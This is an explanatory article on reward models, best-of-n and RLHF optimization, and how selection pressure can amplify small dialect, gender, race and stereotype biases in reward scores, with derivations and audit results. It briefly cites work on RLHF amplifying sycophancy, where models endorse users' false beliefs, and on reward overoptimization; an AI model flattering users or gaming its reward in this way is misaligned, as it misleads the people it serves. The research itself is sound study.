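# How optimization pressure amplifies modest sociodemographic biases in reward models

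## How reward models are trained and optimized against

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a single score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on preference judgments made by people or other AI systems. They then use its scores either to pick the best of several responses from a language model or to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release. The score is a proxy reward for the response's true quality, which nobody can measure directly.

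Proxy reward can differ from true quality in many ways, and some of the differences may be related to sociodemographic traits. A reward model might score an answer slightly lower in African American English than the same answer in standard American English, or rank answers slightly less well for users of one nationality than for users of another. Such a bias can be too small to notice in a single response. But optimization searches through many responses for the highest scores, so a small bias that affects which responses score highest can change a large share of the results.

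### From comparisons to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built an early version of the full pipeline for language models, and its parts are still standard. The prompt was a Reddit post, the responses were short summaries of it, and paid labelers picked the better of two summaries. The released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. On a subset of them, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A comparison is therefore a noisy measure of quality, even when the judges designed the task themselves.

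A model of such judgments has to predict probabilities. In the usual choice, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 gives 52.5%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each response's score plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the larger sum. The result is exactly the logistic formula if the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

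To fit the scores to the recorded choices, developers typically take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs one number, and adjust the parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. This loss is near zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as that margin shrinks or reverses. The loss does not depend on why labelers chose a response, so if they regularly favor one way of writing, a reward model that scores it higher fits the data better.

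The comparisons also leave the zero point of the scores undetermined. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences for that prompt, because the formula uses only differences between scores. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, since judges compare responses to the same prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. They show that equivalent functions yield the same preferences and the same optimal model under the reinforcement-learning objective described below. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the score of a reference response makes the scores unique. In practice, developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries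 averaged zero.

Suppose a reward model deducts the same amount from every response to prompts written in a certain dialect. An auditor who checks for social bias by comparing average scores across dialects will find a gap, even though the deduction doesn't change how the responses to any one prompt are ranked.

### Two ways of using the scores

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to one prompt from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model itself. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to apply extra computation to a query. Rejection sampling selects responses in a similar way, then fine-tunes the model on them. Successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

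The constant per prompt does matter in a variant of rejection sampling where a developer keeps the highest-scoring prompt-response pairs in the whole pool, rather than the best response to each prompt. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four responses to each, the top five pairs include two responses to one prompt and none to another. If the reward model deducted the same amount from every response to a dialect prompt, fewer of those prompts would remain in the training data, even though the comparisons used to train the model don't determine the size of that deduction.

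Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters. It raises the average proxy reward of the model's responses and charges a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, the quantity to maximize is

expected proxy reward − (1/β) × KL(optimized model ‖ starting model)

Here KL, defined below, measures distance, and β is the tilt strength. A larger β means a smaller penalty for the same distance. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β this way. Many other papers, including Rafailov and colleagues', use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse of the tilt strength.

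According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty deters the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still include it as of 2026. The optimal distribution under the penalty has a closed form, an exponential reweighting of the starting model's probabilities. Direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses this form to optimize the same objective directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

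Developers optimize models against reward models because it works. In the Reddit experiment, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained against the reward model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

### Measuring the pressure

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the optimized distribution of responses has moved from the starting one. For each response y, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability π(y) and its old probability π₀(y), then average over the new distribution:

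KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a model gives responses A and B half the time each, and after optimization gives A three quarters of the time, the divergence is 0.75 × log 1.5 + 0.25 × log 0.5, or about 0.13 nats. If the optimized model gives A every time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, and further optimization toward A cannot raise it.

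The standard figure for how far best-of-n sampling moves the response distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation describes each response by its quantile u, the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. The quantile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, while the quantile of the best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives the formula. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so best-of-16 moves the distribution by the same amount whether the scores track accuracy or dialect.

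| n | log n − (n − 1)/n, in nats | Highest possible win rate against a single draw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier papers treated as an equality, is only an upper bound. They used a two-response model like the one above to show how loose the bound can get. If A scores higher, best-of-4 returns B only when all four draws are B, which happens one time in 16. The true divergence is then 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16, the true divergence has leveled off just below 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula overstates the divergence because repeated draws of the same response add nothing new to choose from.

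The gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. The formula is therefore close at moderate n for long free-form answers, where no exact wording has much probability. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", it is loose even at n of about 20. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) still uses it as a bound. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n, judged by proxy reward, beats a fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which gives the win rates in the table.

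The number of draws n, the tilt strength β and the KL divergence all measure optimization pressure, meaning how hard a procedure pushes outputs toward high proxy reward, but they are not interchangeable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. A model can drift in ways unrelated to reward, and that drift still adds to the KL.

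The tilt strength β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them does not affect it. Partly because reward models score on different scales, researchers commonly normalize scores before comparing models, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

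### The argument for amplification

The claim that optimization turns modest group biases into large ones needs four premises, and it fails if any of them does:

1. Reward models make group-dependent errors: proxy reward departs from true quality by an amount whose distribution varies with a social group.
2. The errors differ among the candidates that compete with one another.
3. Selecting high scores selects the errors.
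4. The pressure that developers apply in practice is strong enough for this to matter.

The training loss gives reason to expect these errors wherever labelers' choices correlate with social group, but only measurement can establish that they exist. A reward model can do well on benchmarks and still have them, because benchmarks mostly report accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks correctly, and a score gap of 0.1 between groups would barely change that share. Razin and colleagues add that accuracy on a benchmark's fixed responses may be misleading when the model being trained produces different ones.

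An error in the reward model affects optimization only if it differs among responses to the same prompt, because adding a constant to all of their scores doesn't change their relative ranking. A deduction applied equally to every response to a dialect speaker's question therefore cancels out, while a deduction for responses written *in* dialect puts them at a disadvantage against standard English responses to the same prompt. The starting model's responses must also vary in the trait being rewarded or penalized. Shapira and colleagues show that under reinforcement learning, the change in a trait's frequency scales with p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's responses that have the trait. If the starting model almost never writes in dialect, a penalty on dialect can reduce its frequency only slightly.

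Mathematical results firmly support the claim that selection picks up errors along with quality. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which proxy reward is true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. The gain in proxy reward from selection then divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. For best-of-n, Shapira and colleagues prove an exact rule for any trait of a response: its expected frequency changes by n times the covariance, under the starting model, between having the trait and u^(n−1), where u is again the score quantile. When n is large, u^(n−1) is close to zero for all but the top scorers, so a trait spreads if the top scorers have it more often than the rest. They study sycophancy, the tendency of models to endorse a user's false beliefs, but the rule applies equally to traits that accompany better answers, so the spread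 of a trait is not by itself evidence that an error has spread.

The amount of optimization pressure developers apply is partly documented. Rejection sampling with 10 to 30 responses per prompt applies at most 1.4 to 2.4 nats in the selection step, and reinforcement learning usually applies more. Strong enough pressure can cause overoptimization, where more proxy reward brings less true quality. Whether ordinary pressure enlarges a small group-dependent error depends on the error's size relative to the spread of scores among the candidates.

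## What counts as a group-dependent error, and what counts as amplification

For a response connected with a social group g, a reward model's error splits into a constant part and a random part:

proxy reward = true quality + b(g) + s(g) × ε

Here ε is noise with mean zero and standard deviation one. The score offset b(g) is a bonus or penalty applied to every response connected with the group. The error spread s(g) is how widely the errors in individual scores scatter around that offset. A reward model can have either fault without the other. It might deduct 0.1 from every response in a dialect but otherwise rank them perfectly, or it might score two dialects equally on average but rank responses in one of them much less accurately.

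The same amount of scatter does more damage when the responses differ less in quality. Reliability measures this as the variance of true quality divided by the variance of proxy reward. If the scatter is independent of true quality, the square root of reliability is the correlation between proxy reward and true quality. When true quality has a standard deviation of 1, scatter with a standard deviation of 1.02 gives a correlation of 0.7, and scatter with a standard deviation of 1.33 gives 0.6.

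Fairness research on reward models uses definitions of both kinds, and a reward model can meet either one while failing the other. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines group fairness as equal average reward across groups for equally good material, which is a condition on offsets. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) requires the reward model to be equally likely to rank response pairs correctly in each group, which is closer to a condition on reliability.

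### Where the group sits

The group can be defined by the response's dialect, a stereotype it repeats, or the person it depicts. Candidates for the same prompt can then belong to different groups and compete with one another. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that the race and gender of the person in a generated image significantly predict the scores of image reward models.

The group can also be a property of the prompt or the user, as when someone asks a question in a dialect or one that mostly economists ask. All candidate responses to that prompt then belong to the same group.

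Finally, the error can depend on which group the annotators belong to. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on personalized reward models, notes that the majority group usually dominates the training data, so a model trained on everyone's judgments tends to learn the majority's preferences. Its scores then have an offset in favor of responses the majority likes, or are less reliable for users from the minority.

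One dialect can appear in several of these places. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on standard English texts and on versions that rule-based software had translated into African American English. When the prompt and both responses were translated, the models picked the preferred response 4 percentage points less often on average, which is a loss of reliability. When a dialect response was compared with its standard English original under the same dialect prompt, all 17 models scored the standard version higher on average. This is an offset on the response, and it affects which candidate wins.

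### Why an offset on the prompt cancels

If a reward model adds a constant c to every response to prompt x because of who wrote the prompt, the ranking stays the same, so best-of-n picks the same response. The constant also drops out of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the optimal distribution is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(βr(x, y)) / Σ π₀(y′ | x) e^(βr(x, y′))

where the sum runs over all responses y′. Replacing r with r + c multiplies the numerator by e^(βc) and every term in the denominator by the same factor, so the factor divides out.

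This limits what some audits can establish. Song and colleagues had eight reward models score 2,000 expert-written abstracts from each of eight academic fields, with a prompt that asked for an abstract to fit the paper's title. Average scores differed significantly between fields for all eight models. But each prompt had only one response, so the data cannot show whether a model deducts points from any abstract for an economics title or deducts them for the way economists write. Only the second kind of deduction can change how the model ranks responses to the same prompt. Their summary measure also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores, because it divides the largest difference between fields by the mean score.

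The cancellation is exact only for the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a term depending only on the prompt can still affect training, because without a baseline to absorb it, the gradient can have high variance and learning can become unstable.

Errors of scale do not cancel either. Rescaling the scores acts like changing β, so if the scores on one group's prompts are stretched, reinforcement learning pushes harder on those prompts, while best-of-n is unaffected. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way and still produce different optimized models, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Yang (2025) writes in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models with the same preference rankings will yield the same trained model, which is true of best-of-n but not of the KL-regularized objective.

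### Why unequal reliability does not cancel

Take two groups of users with the same starting model, the same variation in true quality and no offsets. The reward model's correlation with true quality is 0.7 for group A and 0.6 for group B. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, derive the effect of best-of-n on the assumption that proxy reward and true quality follow a joint normal distribution:

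1. The highest of n proxy rewards lies, on average, e(n) standard deviations above the mean, where e(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.
2. Under joint normality, a response whose proxy reward is z standard deviations above average has an expected true quality ρz standard deviations above average, where ρ is the correlation.
3. The expected gain in true quality is therefore ρ × e(n) standard deviations.

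The benefit gap, the difference between what the two groups gain, is 0.1 × e(n). The gaps in the table come from unrounded gains.

| n | e(n) | Gain for group A (ρ = 0.7) | Gain for group B (ρ = 0.6) | Benefit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 1.94 | 0.32 |

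Both groups gain at every n, and group B always gains 86% as much as group A. Optimization therefore "amplifies" the inequality if one measures the difference between the groups' gains, but not if one measures their ratio. The difference also grows slowly, since going from 4 draws to 100 takes 25 times as much computation and multiplies the gap by about 2.4.

For reinforcement learning, the gap in quality gains depends on what is held equal across groups. If the optimized model moves K nats from the starting model for each group, the gain is ρ × √(2K), which gives a gap of 0.20 standard deviations at 2 nats. But developers usually set one tilt strength, β, for all prompts. If the noise adds to true quality, the exact optimum raises average quality by β times the variance of true quality, which is the same for both groups, although group B's responses drift further from the starting model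 for the same improvement. The gap returns if the reward model's scores are compressed for the group it predicts less well, so that a one-point difference in score means, on average, a one-point difference in quality. The gain is then β × ρ² times the variance of true quality, or 0.49β against 0.36β when that variance is 1.

The normal distribution is a reasonable first approximation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the judgments of a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They concluded that optimizing against a reward model resembles choosing among independent normal draws with noisy information about which is best. In their idealized model, the gain in true quality cannot exceed √(2K) or √(2 log(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations, whichever is lower. Here K is the optimization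 pressure in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose we apply the second limit to each group separately, and pM is 10,000 for one group and 1,000 for the other. The limit is then 4.5 standard deviations for the first group and 3.9 for the second. It becomes the lower of the two limits only above 9.9 and 7.6 nats respectively, well above the pressure of ordinary rejection sampling. At lower pressure, a shortage of data about a group could do harm only by lowering the correlation.

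Measured correlations can be much lower and more uneven than 0.7 and 0.6. Zhang and He studied personalized writing tasks, treating word overlap with the user's own text as true quality. For product reviews, reward models trained separately for each user had a mean correlation of 0.43, but the correlation was below 0.1 for a quarter of the users. By the formula, those users would gain less than 0.2 standard deviations from best-of-30, compared with about 0.9 for a user at the mean correlation. The task had only 20 users, and these differences are between individuals rather than social groups. Zhang and He also warn that the correlation tends to be lower among the highest-scoring responses, which are the ones best-of-n selects, so a correlation measured over all responses will overstate the gain.

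### Three measures of amplification

Composition shift is the change in how often a group or group-linked trait appears in the outputs. The benefit gap compares gains in true quality between groups of users. The change in score gap compares the difference in average proxy reward between groups before and after optimization. The three can move independently, as these cases show for best-of-100 with true quality at a standard deviation of 1:

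| Error | Composition shift | Benefit gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant penalty of 0.5 on one group's prompts | None | None | Stays at 0.5 |
| A penalty of 0.1 on responses in one of two equally common, equally good dialects, with no noise | 6 points | None | Shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.02 |
| Correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 for two groups of users | None | 0.25 | Grows from 0 to 0.60, in favor of the group that gains less |

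In the dialect case, the penalized dialect falls from 50% of outputs to about 44%. If both dialects have the same spread of scores, a small offset of d standard deviations of proxy reward shifts the share by roughly p(1 − p) × d × e(n), where p is the trait's starting share. Unequal spread changes the dialects' shares even without an offset. The score gap between the two dialects' winning responses shrinks because a penalized response wins only if it scores nearly as high as the other winners.

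When the correlations are unequal, group B's raw scores are noisier and more spread out, so its winning responses have higher proxy rewards, at 4.18 above average compared with 3.58 for group A. An auditor who tracked only the average proxy reward of the outputs would think group B was better served.

### Traits that accompany better answers

Suppose the reward model has no error, and responses with some trait are better by 0.1 standard deviations on average. Best-of-100 then raises the trait's share from 50% to 56%, the same increase that a spurious bonus of 0.1 would cause. Experiments therefore need to control for quality, and a natural control is the shift that selection by true quality would produce from the same number of responses. If the trait carries both a real advantage of 0.1 and a spurious bonus of 0.1, its share rises by about 12 points, about 6 of which are due to the error.

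Lamparth and colleagues call a trait spurious if, given the prompt and the response's other features, it carries no further information about true quality. Length is usually not spurious by this definition, because longer answers can be more complete, but a reward model can still overvalue it. They add that preference data alone cannot fully determine which traits are spurious, because different reward functions can explain the same choices.

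Replying in the user's dialect is a harder case because its value depends on the user and the occasion. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English a model should use in seven situations. Participants tended to prefer mainstream English in formal settings such as email and were more open to African American English in casual ones. Many wanted to choose for themselves. *Finding A Voice* (2025) found that text chatbots using African American English did no better than standard English ones, even among speakers of the dialect, although users preferred an African American voice in spoken interactions. Participants in that study judged other people's conversations, which may have muted their reactions.

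A lower score for a dialect reply to a dialect prompt is not necessarily an error, since a user may not want dialect in a work email even if they want it in a text message. The 4-point accuracy loss that Mire and colleagues found is easier to classify. Both responses in each pair were in the dialect, so the loss counts as an error whether or not replies should match the user's speech, provided the translation did not change which response was better.

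### A starting model that is already skewed

The factor p(1 − p), which Shapira and colleagues also found for reinforcement learning, keeps the shift small when a trait is already rare. With the same penalty of 0.1 and best-of-100, a dialect that starts at 5% of responses falls to about 3.9%. That is a composition shift of about 1 percentage point, compared with 6 points for a dialect that starts at 50%. The more skewed system looks less affected in percentage points, but the dialect loses over a fifth of its share, compared with an eighth when it starts at 50%. The change in odds is a fairer comparison, and the odds of a dialect response fall by about 22% in both cases.

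Outputs can be very unequal even when the shift is small, because most of the inequality can come from the starting model. Conversely, a spurious bonus for the rarer dialect would still be a scoring error, even though it would move the outputs toward balance.

### When groups disagree about quality

The analysis so far assumes that each response has one true quality. Suppose instead that two groups judge the same responses differently, with a correlation of 0.5 between their judgments. One group supplies 80% of the training comparisons, and the reward model learns the weighted average of the two views without any noise. Its scores correlate at 0.98 with the majority's judgments and at 0.65 with the minority's. The benefit gap is 0.34 standard deviations at n = 4 and 0.82 at n = 100, larger than in the earlier example. More data in the same proportions would not narrow the gap, because the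 reward model has already learned the average perfectly.

Raters can disagree in this way without being careless. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses under a shared rubric. Single-rater reliability was only 0.09 to 0.30, and interviews showed that the consistent differences between the psychiatrists came from incompatible clinical frameworks. The opinion-survey questions that Yang used to compare reward models with demographic groups have no correct answers.

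One option is to define true quality as the average judgment of a chosen population. This makes "error" well defined, but the choice of population decides whose dissent counts as error. The alternative is to give each group its own measure of quality and report how much each gains by its own standards. The benefit gap still makes sense then, but it compares standard deviations of two different scales, and one unit may not matter equally to both groups. Composition shift avoids this problem because it requires no judgment of quality, but that also means it cannot show whether anyone is worse off. A group's own standard is itself an average. The Black Americans whom Sandoval and colleagues surveyed disagreed about when a model should use African American English, so a single standard for them would hide that disagreement.

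## How large the measured group biases in reward models are

Here, d is a score offset measured in standard deviations of the scores for responses to the same prompt. Under the approximation given earlier, if a trait starts at a 50% share, best-of-16 changes that share by 4 percentage points when d is 0.1 and by 22 points when d is 0.5.

Few audits report d. Most compare two versions of a text that differ only in the group trait, and report how often one version scores higher. Some report the paired effect size, which is the average gap between the versions divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. Two versions of one text usually get similar scores, so the gaps vary less than the scores themselves, and the paired effect size tends to overstate d. If r is the correlation between the two versions' scores across responses to one prompt, then

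d = paired effect size × √(2(1 − r))

The paired effect size equals d when r = 0.5, but at r = 0.9 a paired effect size of 0.5 corresponds to a d of 0.22. Win rates can also be converted to paired effect sizes if the gaps are normally distributed. For example, a version that scores higher in 69% of pairs has a paired effect size of 0.5.

### Dialect in the response

Mire and colleagues based their software translations on 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. When the 17 models scored the standard and dialect versions of a response to a dialect prompt, the paired effect sizes ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 in favor of standard English, with a median of 0.55. When the prompt was in standard English, they ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, with a median of 0.62. Writing the prompt in the dialect therefore only slightly reduces the penalty on dialect answers.

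These effects could be large enough to matter. If r is 0.9, the median model has a d of 0.25, and best-of-16 sampling would cut dialect responses from 50% of outputs to just under 40%. If r is 0.5, best-of-16 would cut them to about a quarter of outputs.

The results were very different on a second dataset of 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets in African American English with rewrites in standard English. The paired effect sizes ran from −0.65 to 0.34, with a median of −0.05. Six models scored the standard English versions significantly higher, and nine scored the dialect versions significantly higher.

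Neither dataset is ideal. Linguistics students who speak the dialect gave one part of the translation software 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness, so awkward writing may have lowered the models' scores. The tweets sound natural, but they don't resemble a chatbot's answers, and Mire and colleagues had to score them with an empty prompt.

The datasets also differ in that the benchmark's dialect texts were rewritten from standard English, while in most of the tweet pairs the dialect text is the original. A reward model that scored original text above rewritten text, whatever the dialect, would produce something like both results. Answers that dialect speakers wrote to ordinary chatbot prompts would help settle whether this explains the results.

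Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, provides some evidence against the awkwardness objection. She compared texts by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts them. Dialect text produced by similar translation rules had 3.1 times the perplexity of its standard English original, and the human-written tweets had 2.9 times the perplexity of their standard English rewrites. Relative to the standard English versions, then, the software's dialect was only slightly harder for a language model to predict than human-written dialect. But predictable text can still be badly written, and the two sets of texts cover different subjects.

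### Dialect and subject matter in the prompt

Elle, who wrote *Reward Model Perspectives* under the name Yang, tested ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,200 reasoning problems. Each problem appeared in standard English and in African American English, with the same correct answer attached to both versions. Eight of the ten models gave the two versions significantly different average scores, but no type of problem showed an effect size above 0.25. Programming problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in African American English.

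These effects are smaller than those Mire and colleagues found, but that doesn't show that dialect bias has declined in newer models. Elle's test changes only the question, so the gap could come from a constant deduction for the prompt, which cancels out when responses to the same prompt are compared.

Another of Elle's tests did put the dialect in the response. The models scored isolated words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Fragments found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher on average than fragments found only in the standard English texts, such as "Calculate". This is weak evidence of a preference for the dialect, because the words also differ in meaning, but it counts against the idea that reward models simply deduct points for dialect vocabulary.

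Elle also looked for dialect gaps in the language models from which reward models are built. Across nine base models, prediction loss was about 0.56 nats per token higher on the dialect versions. She then compared the parameter updates that different texts would produce in training, on a scale where identical updates score 1. The updates from the standard English and dialect versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters in a standard English problem had about as large an effect as translating it into dialect. A reward model may therefore be worse at processing the dialect even before it is trained on preference data. Elle trained no models, though, so her results cannot show that this causes the differences in reward.

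Song and colleagues compared abstracts from eight academic fields, so the prompt and the response varied together. Their test statistics imply that the standard deviation of the eight fields' average scores is 0.18 to 0.48 times the spread of scores within a field, depending on the model. This measure weakens their conclusion that the best reward models were also the fairest. They based that conclusion partly on Nemotron-4-340B, then at the top of RewardBench, which had a small maximum gap relative to its mean score. Relative to the spread of scores within a field, however, Nemotron's differences are the second largest of the eight models, at 0.43.

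### Stated identity

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical answers, so the group is mentioned in the response. Their main case is a reward model they trained from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Reddit users' votes on legal advice. The "woman" version scored higher than the "man" version 90% of the time, and "I am black." scored higher than "I am white." 79% of the time. These win rates correspond to paired effect sizes of 1.3 and 0.8.

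The same experiment contains a better estimate of d than these seemingly enormous effects. Kumar and colleagues also attached the sentences to pairs of different answers, one of which the voters had preferred. Without the sentences, the model ranked 79% of the pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 70% when the preferred answer had the "man" sentence and the other had the "woman" sentence, and rose to 85% when the sentences were swapped. For race, the corresponding figures were 69% and 86%.

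If the differences between real answers are normally distributed, these swings imply an offset of about 0.3 standard deviations of the scores among answers to one post, for both gender and race. The paired effect sizes overstate d by a factor of nearly five for gender and about two and a half for race.

Applying the same factors to dialect would reduce Mire and colleagues' median of 0.55 to between 0.1 and 0.2. The true figure is probably higher, because translation changes every sentence, so the gaps between versions should vary more from text to text.

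The sentences are artificial, since chatbots don't normally begin an answer by stating a gender. Answers with any of the sentences beat the bare answer at least 90% of the time, so part of the effect is a reaction to having a personal statement at all. The reward model also read both answers together and compared them, while most current ones score each answer separately. Kumar and colleagues found similar sensitivity in all seven architectures they tried, but these were older models with at most 13 billion parameters.

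### Stereotypes in the response

A reward model can also favor text that repeats a stereotype about the people it describes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models, and analyzed five leading ones in detail. It used StereoSet, which pairs short contexts with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an irrelevant continuation, and recorded which continuation scored higher.

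Skywork-8B, one of the five, has opposite biases that nearly cancel in its overall average. It scored the stereotypical continuation above the anti-stereotypical one in 64% of pairs for gender and 58% for professions, but in 43% for race and 40% for religion, which left the overall figure at 51%. The wider set of models shows a similar split. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and 12 favored occupational ones, and none significantly favored the reverse. For race, seven favored the stereotype and seven the opposite.

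The cancellation does not stop these biases from affecting optimization, because optimization selects among responses to a single prompt. If someone asks for a story about a nurse, an offset in favor of gender stereotypes affects which story is selected, and an offset against religious stereotypes on other prompts does not correct it.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also used WinoGender, in which sentences about people in various occupations differ only in whether the pronoun is male, female or neutral. Skywork-8B scored the male version above the female one in 73% of pairs, while another leading model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the female version higher in 65%. ArmoRM-8B favored neither version overall. But on StereoSet, ArmoRM-8B had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models, at 67%.

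The two results for ArmoRM-8B need not conflict. A model that scores "he" higher for engineers and "she" higher for nurses can reward stereotypes without preferring either pronoun overall. The average size of ArmoRM-8B's gaps within occupations is only 0.002, but this may not be negligible, because the figure is in raw reward units and Song and colleagues found that the model's average scores all lie close to zero. An auditor who relied on WinoGender's overall win rate could miss a bias that shifts characters toward male in some occupations and female in others.

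The size of these biases also depends on the prompt's wording. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence changed 9% to 32% of individual WinoGender decisions and reduced Skywork-8B's preference for the male version from 73% to 61%. On StereoSet, the direction of the five models' gender, profession and race biases mostly stayed the same after a similar change, so at least for stereotypes, the direction of bias is better established than its size.

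A reward model can also overcorrect. Four of the five models scored a relevant but stereotypical sentence above an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs, as they should if relevance matters. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text reduced that share to 13%.

Choosing a model with a better benchmark score would help with only some of these biases. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.52. For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which is not statistically significant. The correlations for race and religion come mostly from differences between base model families, so a reward model's base model family predicts its biases better than its RewardBench rank does.

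### People in generated images

The scoring audit in *Bias at the End of the Score* covers reward models that judge how well an image fits a prompt or how much people would like it. The researchers used three datasets of matched images in which the perceived race and gender of the person change while the rest stays nearly the same. They rescaled each model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 within each dataset, then ran a regression for each prompt of the score on race, gender and their interaction. The coefficients are therefore gaps measured in standard deviations of the scores across a whole dataset, not among candidates for one prompt.

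Occupations produced the largest gender gaps, accounting for about 27 of the 30 prompts with the widest gaps, on average across the models. The gaps tended to follow US employment statistics, with women's faces scoring higher for jobs done mostly by women and men's faces for jobs done mostly by men. All the exceptions favored men's faces, which scored higher for many majority-female occupations. The effect was weaker when the image included a uniform or a workplace, which suggests that the models rely more on gender when the image contains few other clues.

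Unless the user asks for a typical nurse, a portrait of a male nurse fits the prompt "a photo of a nurse" as well as a portrait of a female nurse, so these gaps count as errors. The race results are harder to fit into that account. Two models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest on average, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". But average ranks don't show how large a gap is. A group whose images score slightly higher in every comparison gets the best possible rank, even though ordinary differences between candidate images could easily outweigh that margin.

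Some of the matched images also differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details, so a model might be reacting to earrings rather than to gender. This matters more for correcting the reward model than for predicting the effects of selection, because a penalty on earrings would still remove more women than men from the winning images if women in the candidate images wear them more often.

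### The text offsets in comparable units

The table gives the text results in standard deviations. Where the comparison has a fixed direction, a positive figure means the reward model favors the standard English version or the stereotype. The ranges are across models.

| Study and comparison | Where the group sits | Gap | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, software translations, dialect prompts | Response | 0.34 to 0.85 | Paired effect size |
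| Mire and colleagues, human-written texts | Response, with an empty prompt | −0.65 to 0.34 | Paired effect size |
| Elle, reasoning problems | Prompt | At most 0.25 in either direction | Paired effect size |
| Song and colleagues, academic fields | Prompt and response together | 0.18 to 0.48 | Spread of field averages, relative to scores within a field |
| Kumar and colleagues, stated gender or race, one model | Response | About 0.3 | d, estimated from accuracy |
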